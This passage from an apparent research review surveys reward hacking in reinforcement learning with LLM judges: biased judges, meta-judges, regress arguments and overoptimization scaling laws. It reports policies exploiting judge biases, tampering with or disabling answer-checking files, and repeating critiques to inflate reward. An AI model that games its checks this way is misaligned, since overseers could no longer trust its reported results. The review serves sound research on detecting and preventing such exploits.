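A lone symbol is never a good answer, but a polite closing or a tidy format can appear in good and bad answers alike. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such features with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to a judge. One judge scores the answer's quality, a second checks for the chosen feature, and the reward is

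quality score + 0.5 if the answer has the feature

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions and on medical questions, with four biases for each task. The model exploited six of the eight biases. The table shows when exploitation began and each feature's odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does, calculated from answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

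| Task | What the judge favoured | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Polite closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | A set phrase | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally found a bias sooner when the feature the judge favored coincided with good answers. One explanation is that training on quality makes such a feature more common before the policy has learned anything about the bias. Soubki and colleagues observed this kind of effect in a small model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on correctness. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion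 too.

The link in CHERRL is weak, however. Over the first 30 steps, the odds ratio was 1.01 for the rigid format and 0.78 for the set medical phrase, yet the policy exploited the phrase 210 steps sooner. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the policy writes the feature. The policy never exploited two biases, polite closings in the instruction task and a rigid format in the medical task. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect this is because the policy rarely wrote those features, which would fit the exposure account.

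Once exploitation began, it grew faster when the policy could easily produce the feature. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for three of them, but in only 66% for the rigid format. The rigid format was also the only exploited feature that spread slowly, and its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

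A bias that the policy finds late can still do a lot of damage. On a medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias, but only 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise. It scored 43.2 and 44.4 after training with the two biases it found much earlier. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, also found that the damage a flaw does depends on how it is linked to good answers. They trained policies on arithmetic with an exact checker altered to accept any answer containing a certain three-word phrase, and repeated this with about 60 phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear in correct answers made accuracy level off too early, at 68% in one example. If a common phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, accuracy could collapse, to 2% in another example.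 Rarer phrases linked to wrong answers usually died out, and one such run reached 89%, about as high as with the unaltered checker.

### Where the first attempts come from

Fine-tuning data can give a policy its first examples of a trick even when nobody plants them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained models on number puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the files that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. That model had cheated in 1.2% of them, and the usual filter kept those because they passed the tests. When reinforcement learning resumed, two of the six models began tampering within 100 steps and eventually did so in 80% to 90% of their answers.

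The examples also influenced which flaw the models exploited. Both models could either disable the check or change the puzzle's target number. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the examples of cheating almost always disabled the check, as the stronger model had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered tampering without such examples changed the target number instead.

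Some models resisted even after fine-tuning, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the share of bad examples doesn't fully determine the risk. Other policies find a judge's flaws without being shown examples. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

These cases support the general idea of exposure, but they don't test whether it predicts which flaw a policy finds first. The evidence for that still comes from one small policy, planted patterns and runs of 300 steps. A larger policy might invent an exploit nobody thought to measure, as the policies of Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale did by making up rules.

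### Delaying exploitation and preventing it

Lyu and colleagues did not vary how long a given judge reasoned, so the implications of exposure for judge compute are inferred. More reasoning can lower the judge's false-positive rate, but it doesn't directly change how often the policy writes a trick or how many responses it submits. Averaging several votes from the same judge leaves exposure unchanged.

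Across the 12 runs with exploitation, the step at which it began was close to

281 / exposure^1.03

For the trick that the policy writes 2% of the time, the formula predicts that exploitation starts around step 85. If longer reasoning halved the false-positive rate from 63% to 31.5%, the predicted start would roughly double to about step 170. That delay only helps if training ends or the policy changes its behaviour before then. The real delay could be longer, because the formula was fitted only to winning patterns and may predict exploitation too early for weak ones. It predicts exploitation within 300 steps for exposures down to about 0.94, but nothing below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

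CHERRL provides some direct evidence that a smaller bonus delays exploitation. The policy still exploited both biases when the bonus was reduced from 1 to 0.3, but it started later, at step 133 instead of step 70 for the set medical phrase and at step 316 instead of step 262 for the rigid format.

A lower false-positive rate can prevent exploitation if honest answers get more reward than the trick. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a policy ignored a trigger that worked only half the time and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. When the same trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. One policy began to collapse and then recovered after about step 100. The policies could learn to solve about nine in ten problems, so honest answers eventually got more reward than a trick that failed half the time.

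On problems the policy almost never solves, the false-positive rate has to be much lower, near zero, to remove the flaw. The policy's average acceptance rate on these problems is close to zero, so even a trick that works 5% of the time beats an honest attempt. The judge xVerify came close to a zero false-positive rate without long reasoning. It may write at most 16 tokens, but it accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

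A judge with a low average error rate can still be exploited if it accepts one pattern that the policy often writes. Suppose a judge accepts 13 patterns 40% of the time and a fourteenth 63% of the time. If longer reasoning eliminates the first 13 errors but leaves the last, the average false-positive rate falls from 42% to 4.5%. The fourteenth pattern's exposure stays the same, and if it was already the highest, the predicted start of exploitation does too. One of the judges tested, Qwen3.6-35B, had almost this profile with thinking switched off. It accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems and rejected nearly everything else.

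Fixing only some of a checker's errors can make the trained policy worse. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted numbers slightly above or below the right answer with one that accepted such errors on only one side. The second checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies trained on it ended up less accurate, probably because it consistently pushed their answers in one direction.

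In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the most exposed pattern, the one the policy had exploited before. The policy exploited another pattern instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. Gupta and Joshi describe a more successful defence, in which researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject tricks they had already found. This prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found tricks that the improved judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

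Developers also need to know how often their policy produces each trick, which is hard to measure when the trick is rare. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers, enough to show that a pattern absent from all of them had an exposure of at most 0.19. An exposure of 0.19 is far too low to matter in 300 steps, but their formula, extended well beyond the data, would predict exploitation at around step 1,560. EleutherAI, a research group, is developing a way to estimate the probability of rarer exploits. The method fine-tunes a copy of the policy on known exploits, then uses the copy's reasoning to prompt the original. It still underestimates exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training.

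## Can a judge of judges catch what the judge misses?

If a policy has found a flaw in its judge, asking the same judge again is unlikely to expose it. Developers can instead spend the extra compute on a meta-judge, which scores the judge's judgments. Researchers have used meta-judges to filter votes, train better judges and audit finished verdicts.

### Filtering the votes

DeepSeek-GRM's meta-judge, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model, is a 27-billion-parameter scalar model that scores each sampled critique. By default, only the higher-scoring half of the critiques count towards the total.

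The meta reward model was trained to predict whether sampled judgments of labelled comparisons were correct, meaning that their scores put the right answer first. Some of the judgments came from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so the training data included the kinds of mistakes the meta reward model would later need to filter out. Like the reward used to train DeepSeek-GRM, the correctness labels depend only on the verdict, not the argument for it.

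Suppose answer A is right and answer B contains an error. Three of eight critiques identify the error and give A 8 and B 4. The other five miss it and give A 6 and B 9. Across all eight critiques, B wins by 57 to 54. If the filter keeps the four critiques it ranks highest, and the three sound ones are among them, A wins by 30 to 21. But if no critique identifies the error, B wins whichever four the filter keeps.

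The table shows accuracy in per cent, overall and on two of the four benchmarks, PPE Correctness (checkable problems) and RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness).

| Critiques sampled | Critiques kept | Overall | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All | 70.6 | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| 8 | Best 4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| 32 | All | 71.0 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| 32 | Best 16 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| 32 | Best 8 | 72.7 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
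| 32 | Best 1 | 71.5 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Filtering eight critiques works better than adding up 32. Keeping only the top critique gives the best result on checkable problems and the worst on RMB. A judge may need only one critique of a definite error to reject an answer, whereas judging helpfulness involves weighing several qualities.

Most of the gain on checkable problems comes from tasks with precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4% with the best 16 of 32 critiques. In maths it rose only from 69.4% to 70.0%, and in coding it stayed close to chance. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with checking critiques. A scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues built on the same base model scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness by judging the answers directly, higher than any of the filtered votes. A fairer test of the filter would compare it with adding that model's scores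 to the vote.

### Training a better judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, describes an early attempt to train a judge with a meta-judge. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters served as the policy, the judge and the meta-judge. The policy wrote seven answers to each prompt. The judge wrote eleven judgments of each answer, each with a score out of five, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then picked the answer whose scores varied most, because its judgments were the least certain. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, and the researchers converted the results into ratings like those used in chess.

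This produced training pairs that matched a good answer with a bad one, and others that matched the best judgment with the worst. The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the rejected text less likely. They ran four rounds but trained the judging only in the first two.

On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same training without the meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

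The model improved less as a judge. It agreed with GPT-4 on about 56% of 170 pairs of answers before training and 57% after the last round. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last.

The meta-judge developed strong biases. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the judgment it saw first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Because the meta-judge favored higher scores, the judge learned to be lenient, which makes it easier to exploit. The judge's average score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed.

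Later work gave the meta-judge a firmer basis. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to find errors in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded it for matching human experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward for rejecting a flawed proof even if the error it described did not exist.

To close the loophole, they had experts rate the judge's written analyses and trained a meta-judge on those ratings. The judge's reward became

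reward = format check × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|) × meta-judge's rating

A correct score now earns the judge no reward if the meta-judge rates its analysis 0. The average analysis rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The higher ratings are weaker evidence of better analysis than they seem, because they came from the same meta-judge that supplied the reward and would also rise if the judge had learned to exploit it.

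### Auditing finished verdicts

An auditing meta-judge leaves the judge unchanged and decides which of its verdicts to trust. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reviews this young field, drawing mainly on four studies.

Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) had several models score each verdict against a rubric, combined the scores by averaging, majority vote or discussion, and discarded verdicts that scored below a threshold. According to Silva and colleagues, this improved precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and by about 8% over a single meta-judge. The test used only 350 judgments.

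Precision here is the share of the remaining verdicts that are right, and a filter can raise it by discarding many verdicts. If 60 of 100 verdicts are right and the filter keeps 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, precision rises from 60% to 75%, but 40 answers no longer have a verdict. An evaluator could send those answers to a person. In training, developers would have to leave them out or find another way to score them.

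Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias falls when a meta-judge reads other models' verdicts and either picks one or writes its own. The meta-judge was about as consistent as a single strong judge, with modestly less position bias. Adding a judge without the bias made little difference unless the meta-judge could identify that judge and give it more weight.

### What happens under optimization

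The filtering and auditing experiments measured accuracy on fixed test sets rather than on outputs from a policy in training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did train a policy on its judge's scores, but didn't measure whether those scores drifted away from true quality during training.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closer to a real test. Shao and colleagues used the improved judge to train a policy on 17,503 contest problems that mostly ask for proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proof, and 24% of its reward depended on how accurate and well justified that assessment was. Human experts graded its best proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition.

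A policy that had only learned to fool its judge could not have done this. But the experts graded proofs selected by an extensive search, with up to 64 checks per proof, so the grades don't measure how often the judge accepted bad proofs during training. There was also no matching run without the meta-judge, so its contribution is unclear.

A judge can learn to exploit the meta-judge that scores it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a judge partly on how well its critiques matched those written by people. When the reward measured how many of the human points the judge had covered, the judge wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points and added a learned model called MetaRM. Late in training, the judge began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its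 reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the model that compared the judge's critiques with the human ones to check for repetition first.

In this experiment the judge was the model being trained, and it exploited the process that scored its critiques, much as a policy exploits a judge. A developer who trains a judge against a meta-judge therefore has to watch for overoptimization in the judge as well as in the policy.

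### The regress argument

These results raise an old worry about supervision, which applies to any chain of models that check one another:

1. A judge can accept a bad answer, so its verdicts need checking.
2. A meta-judge can make mistakes too, so its ratings need checking for the same reason.
3. Another model on top would again need checking.
4. An extra layer adds assurance only if it catches errors that the other layers miss, or if something outside the chain has shown it to be reliable.

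So if every model in a chain of judges has the same blind spot and nothing outside the chain checks them, the chain is no more reliable on that blind spot than its first judge.

The first three points are hard to dispute, so the argument turns on how much the layers' errors overlap. Let s be the share of bad answers that every layer misses, and let r be each layer's independent chance of missing any other bad answer. If every layer can veto an answer, n layers accept this share of bad answers:

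s + (1 − s) × rⁿ

Suppose all layers share a blind spot containing s = 5% of bad answers, and each layer independently accepts r = 20% of the rest. One layer then accepts 24% of bad answers, two accept 8.8% and three accept 5.8%. Adding more layers can't bring the rate below 5%. Training can raise the rate much further, because it shifts the policy towards whatever still earns reward. Once 60% of the policy's bad answers fall into the shared blind spot, three layers accept about 60% of all its bad answers.

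Mahran (2026) generalizes the argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Every evaluator has groups of inputs that it can't tell apart, and it must give the same verdict to every input in a group. Mahran's example is a judge that looks only at the final digit of a worked solution. With valid or flawed reasoning and a final digit from 0 to 9, there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only ten. A longer rubric doesn't help if it concerns only the final digit, but a second model that looks at the reasoning does, because it separates solutions that the judge confuses.

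By the same logic, a meta-judge that reads only the critique can't tell two answers apart if the judge wrote the same critique for both. It needs to see the answers too, which exposes it to any text from the policy that could mislead the judge.

Mahran argues that in a long chain of judges, "what fails is not length but grounding". Even if the chain ends, nobody has established that its last judge is good enough, and the models below it can't establish this either. If they could recognize its correct verdicts on cases they confuse, they wouldn't confuse those cases.

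The theory assumes exact groups and, in its main results, fixed responses, but real models are noisy. It also covers only what an evaluator can distinguish. A judge may detect a difference and still reach the wrong verdict, which a meta-judge with the same abilities could then correct. DeepSeek's filter may work partly for this reason, since some of the sampled critiques were already right.

### Is a critique easier to check than an answer?

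One reply to the regress argument is that each layer of judging is easier than the one below it. For proofs, Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, and that language models need fewer examples to learn to do it.

Suppose a policy solves the equation x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x and answers x = 3, which loses the solution x = 0. Assume also that the judge and the meta-judge share a flaw and usually overlook this kind of mistake.

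If the judge writes that every step is correct, the meta-judge has no reported error to confirm. To overturn the verdict, it would have to find the missing solution itself, which the judge has just failed to do. If the judge had instead claimed that 3² is not 9, the meta-judge could have refuted the claim with simple arithmetic. False accusations are easier for a meta-judge to catch than missed errors, but a policy gains reward from the missed errors.

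Shao and colleagues' method for labelling new proofs has the same limitation. The judge writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-judge reviews only those that report a problem. If the meta-judge confirms enough of the harshest analyses, the proof gets their score. If it confirms no problems, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

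Even so, a meta-judge can turn a rare correct judgment into the final verdict, which ordinary voting can't do. Suppose 5% of the judge's analyses mention x = 0. A majority vote would accept the wrong answer almost every time. But there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 analyses mentions it, and the meta-judge can confirm the objection by putting 0 into the equation. With a meta-judge, extra samples are therefore useful against errors that the judge makes most of the time.

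This sensitivity also produces false alarms. If 10% of analyses report a nonexistent error in a correct proof, and the meta-judge wrongly confirms 5% of those reports, then 64 analyses would produce at least one confirmed objection for 27% of correct proofs. Requiring several confirmed objections reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real error that few analyses catch. And if the meta-judge always accepts division by x, even when x could be zero, it may reject the correct objection every time.

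### Anchoring the chain in known answers

Another reply is that the chain can end in something other than a model. An answer key for x² = 3x lists both 0 and 3, so the policy's answer doesn't match it, even if every model in the chain would accept that answer.

DeepSeek trained both of its meta-judges with an anchor of this kind, one on preference labels and the other on expert ratings. Such labels correct only the flaws they cover. If none of the examples involves a lost solution, the meta-judge can still have the flaw after training. The labels also date from before the policy found its exploits, unless developers keep collecting new labels.

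Known answers can also enter the reward during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* tests this on grade-school maths. Despite its title, its evaluators judge answers, not judgments. When a model judged its own solutions, it eventually learned to repeat its answer and insist that this was the only logical conclusion. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. When the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answer for a random 10% of training prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

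The researchers suggest that 1% is enough because the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also matter. It was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of saying "Yes", which punishes a confident "No" very heavily. Suppose that without the key, an empty assurance gets a probability of 0.99 and an honest, correct solution gets 0.95. The assurance then gains about 0.04 in reward. With the key, its probability might fall to 0.001, compared with 0.99 for the honest solution, a loss of about 6.9. If 1% of prompts have the key, the loss averages 0.069 over all prompts and the gain 0.041, so the honest solution earns more reward. If the reward were the probability itself, the loss would average only 0.010 and the gain 0.040, so the assurance would still earn more. A 1% share of known answers might therefore protect much less with a judge that scores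 from 0 to 10.

Essays and medical advice have no answer key, but people can check a sample. If 5% of a policy's outputs contain a trick, a person who reads 60 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This would work well for the refusals that fooled the gold judge in the Meta and Yale experiment, since anyone can recognize a refusal. It takes an expert to notice a subtle gap in a proof, and a persuasive falsehood might fool the expert too.

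Answer keys and human checks don't really end the regress, as Mahran would object, because the person or program that produced them could also be wrong. But developers can still rely on an imperfect check if it doesn't share the flaw the policy is exploiting. For x² = 3x, substituting both numbers into the equation is enough.

### Would a different model family help?

Developers could also choose a meta-judge from another company, hoping that it makes different mistakes. In the example, a model with different training might detect the lost solution. The regress argument would then not apply to this flaw, because the judge and meta-judge would not share it.

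Results from mixed panels are discouraging. In Kohli's panel, models from different developers made strongly correlated errors, and most of the models in the *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* panel came to endorse the same empty justifications. These studies tested judges of answers. A meta-judge might do better because it has a critique to work with, or worse because a fluent critique can lead it to the judge's conclusion.

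Mahran proves that an extra model adds to what a group can distinguish only if it separates two inputs that all the others confuse. The model's developer and the number of models don't matter. Developers could test for this before training by writing pairs of answers that differ in a single flaw and checking whether the meta-judge distinguishes pairs that the judge does not. For the equation, one answer would divide by x and the other would factor it into x(x − 3) = 0 and find both solutions. If both models accept both answers, the meta-judge offers no protection against that mistake.

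## Must judge compute grow as the policy is optimized harder?

A judge that holds up through a short training run may fail in a longer one. If so, developers who train a policy for longer would also have to spend more on each verdict. The usual starting point for this question is a pair of formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 to describe how the gold judge's score changes with optimization pressure:

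best-of-n selection: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The gold reward is the rise in the average gold score since the start of optimization. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. To compute the KL divergence, one takes answers from the optimized policy, divides each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. In best-of-n selection, it depends only on the number of candidates, n:

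KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises with distance, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

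The proxy judges ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As the judges grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of their size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger judge came from a smaller β. These judges returned a number without writing anything, so size was the only kind of judge compute in the experiment.

### Where the peak lies

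In best-of-n selection, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The example in the table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 4 |
| Candidates at the peak | 147 | 24 million |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1 | 2 |
| Gold reward with 24 million candidates | 0 | 2 |

Halving β doubles the best achievable reward and allows a search through about 164,000 times as many candidates before the reward starts to fall. With the weaker judge, searching 24 million candidates would produce an answer no better than a random one.

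In reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps, and halving β would delay the peak to about seven times as many steps. Distances can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain in reward.

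By these formulas, β has to keep falling if the peak is to stay ahead of the policy, but it can fall slowly. The formulas don't give the amount of judge compute needed to halve β. If β fell by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in compute, going from 0.25 to 0.125 would take about 316 times as much compute. If reasoning didn't affect β, no amount of it would be enough. Nobody seems to have measured how α and β depend on the length of a judge's reasoning or on the number of votes.

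### The nearest measurements

Raychev and colleagues came closest, using creative-writing judges of several sizes that either reasoned or gave only a verdict. Across their runs, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 rating points for policies trained on verdict-only judges and 116 for policies trained on reasoning judges. They could not fit a reliable curve against distance because the distances they had saved were smoothed and some were negative. Voting over 5 and 16 chains of thought modestly improved static accuracy, but they trained their policies with a single chain per comparison to save compute.

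Their results also suggest that training against a reasoning judge can stop helping sooner when the policy is stronger. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of runs of about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, since their policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. The two findings may be compatible, because a larger policy could cover the same distance in fewer steps.

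Wang asked whether a judge's safety depends on its lead over the policy or on its own ability. In one pairing, the judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the policy. In another, both models were larger, but the judge had only 4.9 times as many parameters as the policy. Despite the first judge's larger lead, the policy was fooling it substantially after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the second judge, and after moving less than half as far in KL divergence. Keeping a constant lead over a growing policy may therefore be the wrong target, but Wang's 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

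There is better evidence on how a judge's training data should grow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the true improvement that a policy can gain from M labelled comparisons:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to identify which of the remaining answers are better. In best-of-n selection, K is roughly log n − 1, so the number of candidates worth searching grows approximately in proportion to the number of comparisons.

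To test this, they trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold judge. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well. So in this setting, the judge has to improve as optimization gets harder. But the improvement came from more training data, and the judges wrote no reasoning.

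Training without a separate judge doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs.

### When more candidates stop helping

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a model simple enough to solve with algebra. A predictor draws k guesses at a number from a bell curve. A judge scores each guess by its squared distance from the value it treats as correct, with closer guesses scoring higher. A selection rule then favours high-scoring guesses, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly. At temperature zero, the rule always picks the highest-scoring guess, which is best-of-k selection.

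Suppose the right value is 10, the guesses centre on 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge picks the guess closest to 9. A single guess has an average squared error of 5. With about 30 guesses, the one closest to 9 is usually near 10, and the error falls to about 0.25. With many thousands, the chosen guess is very close to 9, and the error rises to 1. The judge's target is equally wrong throughout, but it only makes the result worse once there are enough guesses to choose from.

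Halder and Pehlevan show that if the judge's target is close enough to the truth, more guesses always help. If it is far off, there is a finite best number. When the rule favours high scores only weakly, that number is approximately

best k = (4/3) × t* / (t* − t)

where t is the temperature divided by twice the variance of the guesses, and t* is a threshold that rises as the judge's target moves away from the average guess. A worse judge therefore means a smaller best k. Above the threshold, selection is so gentle that additional guesses do no harm.

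They checked these predictions by having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve grade-school maths problems and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judge the answers. The error was lowest at an intermediate number of candidates and an intermediate temperature. Giving the judge a more detailed prompt lowered the best temperature but left the best number of candidates almost unchanged. The better judge therefore justified relying more on its scores to choose among the same candidates, but not searching more widely. This is one small test, and the improvement came from the prompt, not from longer reasoning.

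Halder and Pehlevan also give a more general condition. Selecting by the judge's score helps when higher scores go with smaller errors, but strong selection can backfire if the worst answers also have the most variable scores.

### A rule that limits the damage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline of best-of-N selection without assuming a particular shape for the judge's errors. Let ε² be the judge's average squared error on the starting policy's answers, with scores from 0 to 1. Up to constant factors, the shortfall from a good policy's reward is at most

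C log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

C is larger when the starting policy rarely writes the kind of answer the good policy would give. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the pool is also more likely to contain an answer the judge badly overrates.

A judge might be perfect except for one trick, which it scores 1 instead of 0. If the starting policy uses the trick in one answer out of 1,000, ε² is only 0.001. A pool of ten candidates contains the trick 1% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 contains it 63% of the time. Whenever the trick is in the pool, the judge rates it at least as high as any honest answer.

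The best N grows in proportion to ε^(−2/3), so halving the judge's error supports only about 1.6 times as many candidates, far less than the 164,000-fold increase from halving β. The two quantities measure different things, and the bound also has to cover the worst case, in which all of the judge's error sits in rare answers with very high scores, the kind of answers that training pushes a policy toward.

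Huang, Block and colleagues propose a more cautious selection rule, which they call inference-time pessimism. It draws an answer with

new probability = old probability × max(0, (judge's score − cutoff) / penalty strength)

The cutoff makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a penalty strength of 0.1, no answer, even a rare and excellent one, can become more than about 11 times as likely as before. The trick could therefore make up at most about 1.1% of the output, however many candidates the rule examines. An ordinary KL penalty of the same strength could make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely.

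They compared the rule with best-of-N selection from 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in a small Phi-3 model's accuracy relative to no selection, with four scalar reward models as judges.

| Judge | Grade-school maths, best-of-N | Grade-school maths, pessimistic | Competition maths, best-of-N | Competition maths, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
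| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The pessimistic rule rescued performance with the weakest judge on grade-school maths, but most of the other differences between the rules are within the margin of error, even though the researchers picked the best penalty strength for the pessimistic rule and used a fixed, very large N for the other. Switching to a better judge helped much more. This fits a proof by Huang, Block and colleagues that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall much below √C × ε. A pessimistic rule can stop extra optimization from doing harm, but raising the best achievable performance requires a more accurate judge or a starting policy that writes good answers more often.

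### Dividing a fixed budget

Compute used by the judge is not available for the policy. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided the compute for a GRPO run between writing answers (search), updating the policy (learning) and scoring (feedback). They compared runs with about the same total compute but different divisions. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on maths problems. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer answers and fewer updates.

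When a simple rule gave the reward, the 3-billion-parameter policy reached its highest training reward with about 72% of the budget spent on updates. The best share fell to about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter judge scored the individual steps. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share doesn't mean the policy needs less learning. The judge now takes up a noticeable part of the budget, which lowers the share of everything else.

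The best division also depended on the measure of success. Accuracy on new problems was usually highest in the runs with the most updates, while a separate judge rated reasoning quality highest in runs with an intermediate number. The best accuracy was 71.4% with the step-by-step judge and 70.8% with a rule that only checked the final answer. That is a difference of three problems out of 500, so using compute on the judge brought no clear gain. However, a judge has least to add in maths with known answers. Wilhelm and Kao treated their runs with different amounts of judge compute as exploratory and left them out of the main evidence, and they didn't measure reward hacking.

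With a reasoning judge, spending more compute on each verdict sharply reduces the number of training steps a fixed compute budget allows. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 32 processors trained the policy and another 32 ran the judge, for about 120 hours. If the judge had needed twice as much compute per verdict, the same budget would have allowed only about 800 steps instead of 1,200. A shorter run also gives the policy less time to learn an exploit, so a fair test has to separate the effect of a better judge from the effect of less training.

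### The case for keeping pace

The main argument for more judge compute is that a longer run reaches rarer flaws. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the step at which exploitation began was almost inversely proportional to exposure, so a run ten times as long should reach flaws with a tenth of the exposure. To stay equally safe, a judge would have to cut its false-positive rate for each trick tenfold. By contrast, in Yin and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, going from low to high reasoning effort cut the attacks' success rate by only about a tenth, which by the same arithmetic would justify a run about 10% longer.

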